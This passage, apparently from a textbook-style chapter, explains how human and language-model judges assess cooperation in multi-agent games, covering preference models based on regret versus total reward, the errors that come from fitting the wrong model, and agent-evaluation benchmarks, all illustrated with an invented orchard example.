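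When people are asked which partner they prefer, their answers may reflect other things they like in a partner as well as cooperation. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) therefore develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 people. In one of its three studies, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. More precise questions can make the judgments easier to interpret, but they still measure only one team member's view of the cooperation.

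### Warm partners in a social dilemma

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used a game called Coins, in which players have conflicting interests. Two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. The researchers trained selfish agents and agents that valued both players' rewards, then made half of each kind act at random half the time.

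After each game, which lasted about a minute, people rated their partner's warmth and competence on five-point scales. In the first two studies they stated which of two partners they preferred, and in the third they chose whether to play another round with the same partner or alone. The table shows odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 50% chance of choosing a partner to 67%.

| People | What they chose | Warmth | Competence | Own score |
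|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Preferred partner | 2.23 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 99 | Preferred partner, in a version with no losses | 2.63 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| 301 | Same partner or playing alone | 2.10 | No significant effect | Not listed here |

The ratios for score come from separate models and use a much smaller unit. If they are per point, a seven-point lead in score in the first study had about the same effect as one point of warmth, because $1.12^7\approx 2.2$. Score mattered, but warmth and competence together predicted the choices better in all three studies. In the third, fit on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.24 for these ratings and 0.10 for score.

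People rated the agents that valued both players' rewards as much warmer than the selfish ones. The agents rated warmer had learned to leave the other player's coins alone, so even brief play can reveal whether a partner cooperates.

More worryingly, people in the first two studies tended to prefer the less competent of equally warm partners. McKee and colleagues leave the reason open, but a less competent partner may leave more coins for the person judging it. Some participants admitted taking coins from generous partners because it was easy, and felt guilty about it. In the orchard, a harvester who judged partners this way could rank a slow, generous agent above a capable one that shares fairly, even if the pair then ate less. An observer has no such interest, so a designer could have players and observers judge the same runs and examine the pairs on which they disagree.

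### Total reward or regret

Even a disinterested judge may compare recordings by something other than total reward, the measure the Bradley–Terry rule assumes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the decisions in a recording fall short of the best available ones.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that agents could still collect from state $s$. If actions have certain results, a clip that starts in $s_0$, ends in $s_1$ and has total reward $R$ has a regret of

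$$V^*(s_0)-\bigl(R+V^*(s_1)\bigr).$$

A clip's regret is the reward its decisions gave up, including reward the agents can no longer collect later. The choice rule keeps its form but replaces a clip's lead in total reward with the amount by which the other clip's regret is larger.

Two invented clips from the orchard are each 100 steps long, with 400 steps still to come. In the first, the agents eat heavily from a well-stocked tree, while in the second they let a nearly bare tree recover. The table shows the number of apples eaten by both agents.

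| Clip | Most they could eat from the start | Eaten in the clip | Most they could eat afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid: 12 apples on the tree fall to 2 | 60 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Recovery: 2 apples on the tree grow to 6 | 20 | 1 | 19 | 0 |

If each apple is worth 0.1, the raid leads by 0.9 in total reward, so a judge who follows total reward chooses it 71% of the time. The recovery leads by 3.5 in regret, so a judge who follows regret chooses it 97% of the time. Knox and colleagues give a similar example in which one car is about to hit a wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. They expect most readers to prefer the escape.

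The two rules agree if recordings start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. The orchard study used rankings of whole runs, which avoids the problem with clips, but apples regrow at random. Two agents might strip the tree to its last apple and still get a high total because the tree happens to recover. A judge who follows regret would still rank them lower for taking the risk.

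Judging decisions instead of results can also reveal more about the reward. An error-free ranking of results could not show whether the cautious or the bold policy was better in the earlier example. A judge who ranks by regret would place the cautious policy's middling run above the bold policy's lucky success if the cautious policy was better, and below it if the bold policy was better. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind are enough to identify a reward whose best policies are the correct ones, even when the judge never makes a mistake.

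They also tested the idea on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who compared clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had small effects. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and rewards fitted by assuming that people choose by regret tended to produce better policies.

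Each move on this grid always had the same result, and the researchers trained people in the task first. Judges can respond to regret only if they recognise good decisions, which is harder in a social dilemma because the best action depends on whose reward counts. Judges therefore need to know whether to assess the regret of one agent or of the joint behaviour. In the earlier example of two harvesters, an agent that grabs while the other holds back gets 8 apples instead of 5, so its own regret is 0, but the pair gets 8 apples instead of 10, so the regret of their joint behaviour is 2.

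### Fitting the wrong rule

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge clips by regret but the designer fits a reward by assuming they judge by total reward. The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its actions. An action's optimal advantage is the negative of its regret, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Judging by regret is therefore exactly equivalent to adding up optimal advantages as if they were rewards. Given unlimited comparisons and a reward that can depend on both state and action, the fit can return these advantages.

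This mistake can be harmless. If agents train on the exact advantages in the same environment, they do best by always taking an action with an advantage of 0, which is also a best action under the true reward.

It can do harm if the learned reward has too simple a form. Suppose the reward in the orchard depends only on the number of apples eaten, and the designer fits it to the raid and the recovery. Agents eat nine fewer apples in the recovery, but its reward must be 3.5 higher, so the fitted reward is about −0.39 per apple, although the true value is +0.1. Agents trained on this reward alone would avoid eating. Fitting other pairs as well may raise the value, but a designer who saw the negative number could wrongly conclude that the judges disliked harvesting.

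Comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal a constant error in the reward for every step, which causes another problem when runs can end early. Suppose the run ends when the last apple is eaten and the fitted advantages are all 0.02 too low. Starting from 12 apples, 500 steps of perfect decisions total −10. Eating everything within 20 steps loses 4.8 for the 48 future apples given up and 0.4 from the error, for a total of −5.2, so the agents would strip the tree to end the run. Knox and colleagues found that the total-reward rule failed badly in tasks that could end early unless they corrected for this.

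Advantages also depend on the environment. If someone will refill the tree tomorrow, eating the last apple today does no harm, but advantages learned under slow regrowth would still penalise it. A reward that counted apples would let the agents adapt.

### Language models as judges

Language models can compare far more recordings than people can, and they have no stake in the harvest. They can already provide useful rankings for teams with a shared goal, as GPT-4o did for Bui and colleagues' StarCraft teams.

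*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) measures how closely language-model judges match experts. It contains 1,302 trajectories of agents carrying out tasks in a web browser. The agents used four language models, and the tasks came from five benchmarks. An expert reviewed each trajectory and recorded whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. Asking about side effects would also be useful in the orchard, where an agent can meet its own goal at another's expense.

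The experts' reviews also showed that the benchmarks' usual rule-based checks, which a judge might replace, tended to miss successful runs. An agent may complete a task in a way that the check's author did not foresee, so agreement with a rule-based check is not always a good test of a judge.

Language models can make the opposite mistake and give credit to runs that failed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses this with RubricForge, a method that learns written grading criteria from runs whose true result is known. In one of its benchmarks, a program checks whether a customer-service agent left the shop's database in exactly the right state. A judge then applies the criteria to new runs without seeing the result. This is useful when checking the result is expensive or unsafe, but the method still needs a trusted formula to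 score the runs it learns from. If that formula misses some successes, the criteria may miss them too.

In reward learning, approving uncooperative runs can do more damage than rejecting cooperative ones. Suppose 20 of 100 orchard runs are cooperative, and the designer ranks every run a judge approves above every run it rejects.

| Judge | Cooperative runs approved | Other runs approved | Judgments that are correct | Pairs that compare two uncooperative runs |
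|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 18 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 82% | 46% |
| Strict | 10 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 90% | 0% |

The lenient judge identifies nearly all the cooperative runs, but almost half its pairs train the reward to give higher scores to whatever made a bad run look good. The strict judge mistakenly ranks some cooperative runs above others. This is usually less harmful, although it could train agents to cooperate only in ways the judge recognises.

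Web browsing and customer service are also limited tests of whether a language model can judge the orchard, because success there means completing a task for a user. A model that can tell whether an agent bought the right product may still overlook that one harvester kept the other away from the tree. A designer could check this by having people and the model judge the same orchard runs and reporting their agreement separately for easy and hard pairs. Suppose 90% of pairs compare a collapse with a healthy orchard, and the model agrees with people on 98% of them. In the other 10%, the run with the larger harvest leaves one agent hungrier, and the model agrees with people on only half. Overall agreement would be about 93%, even though the model performed at chance on the pairs where efficiency and fairness conflict.
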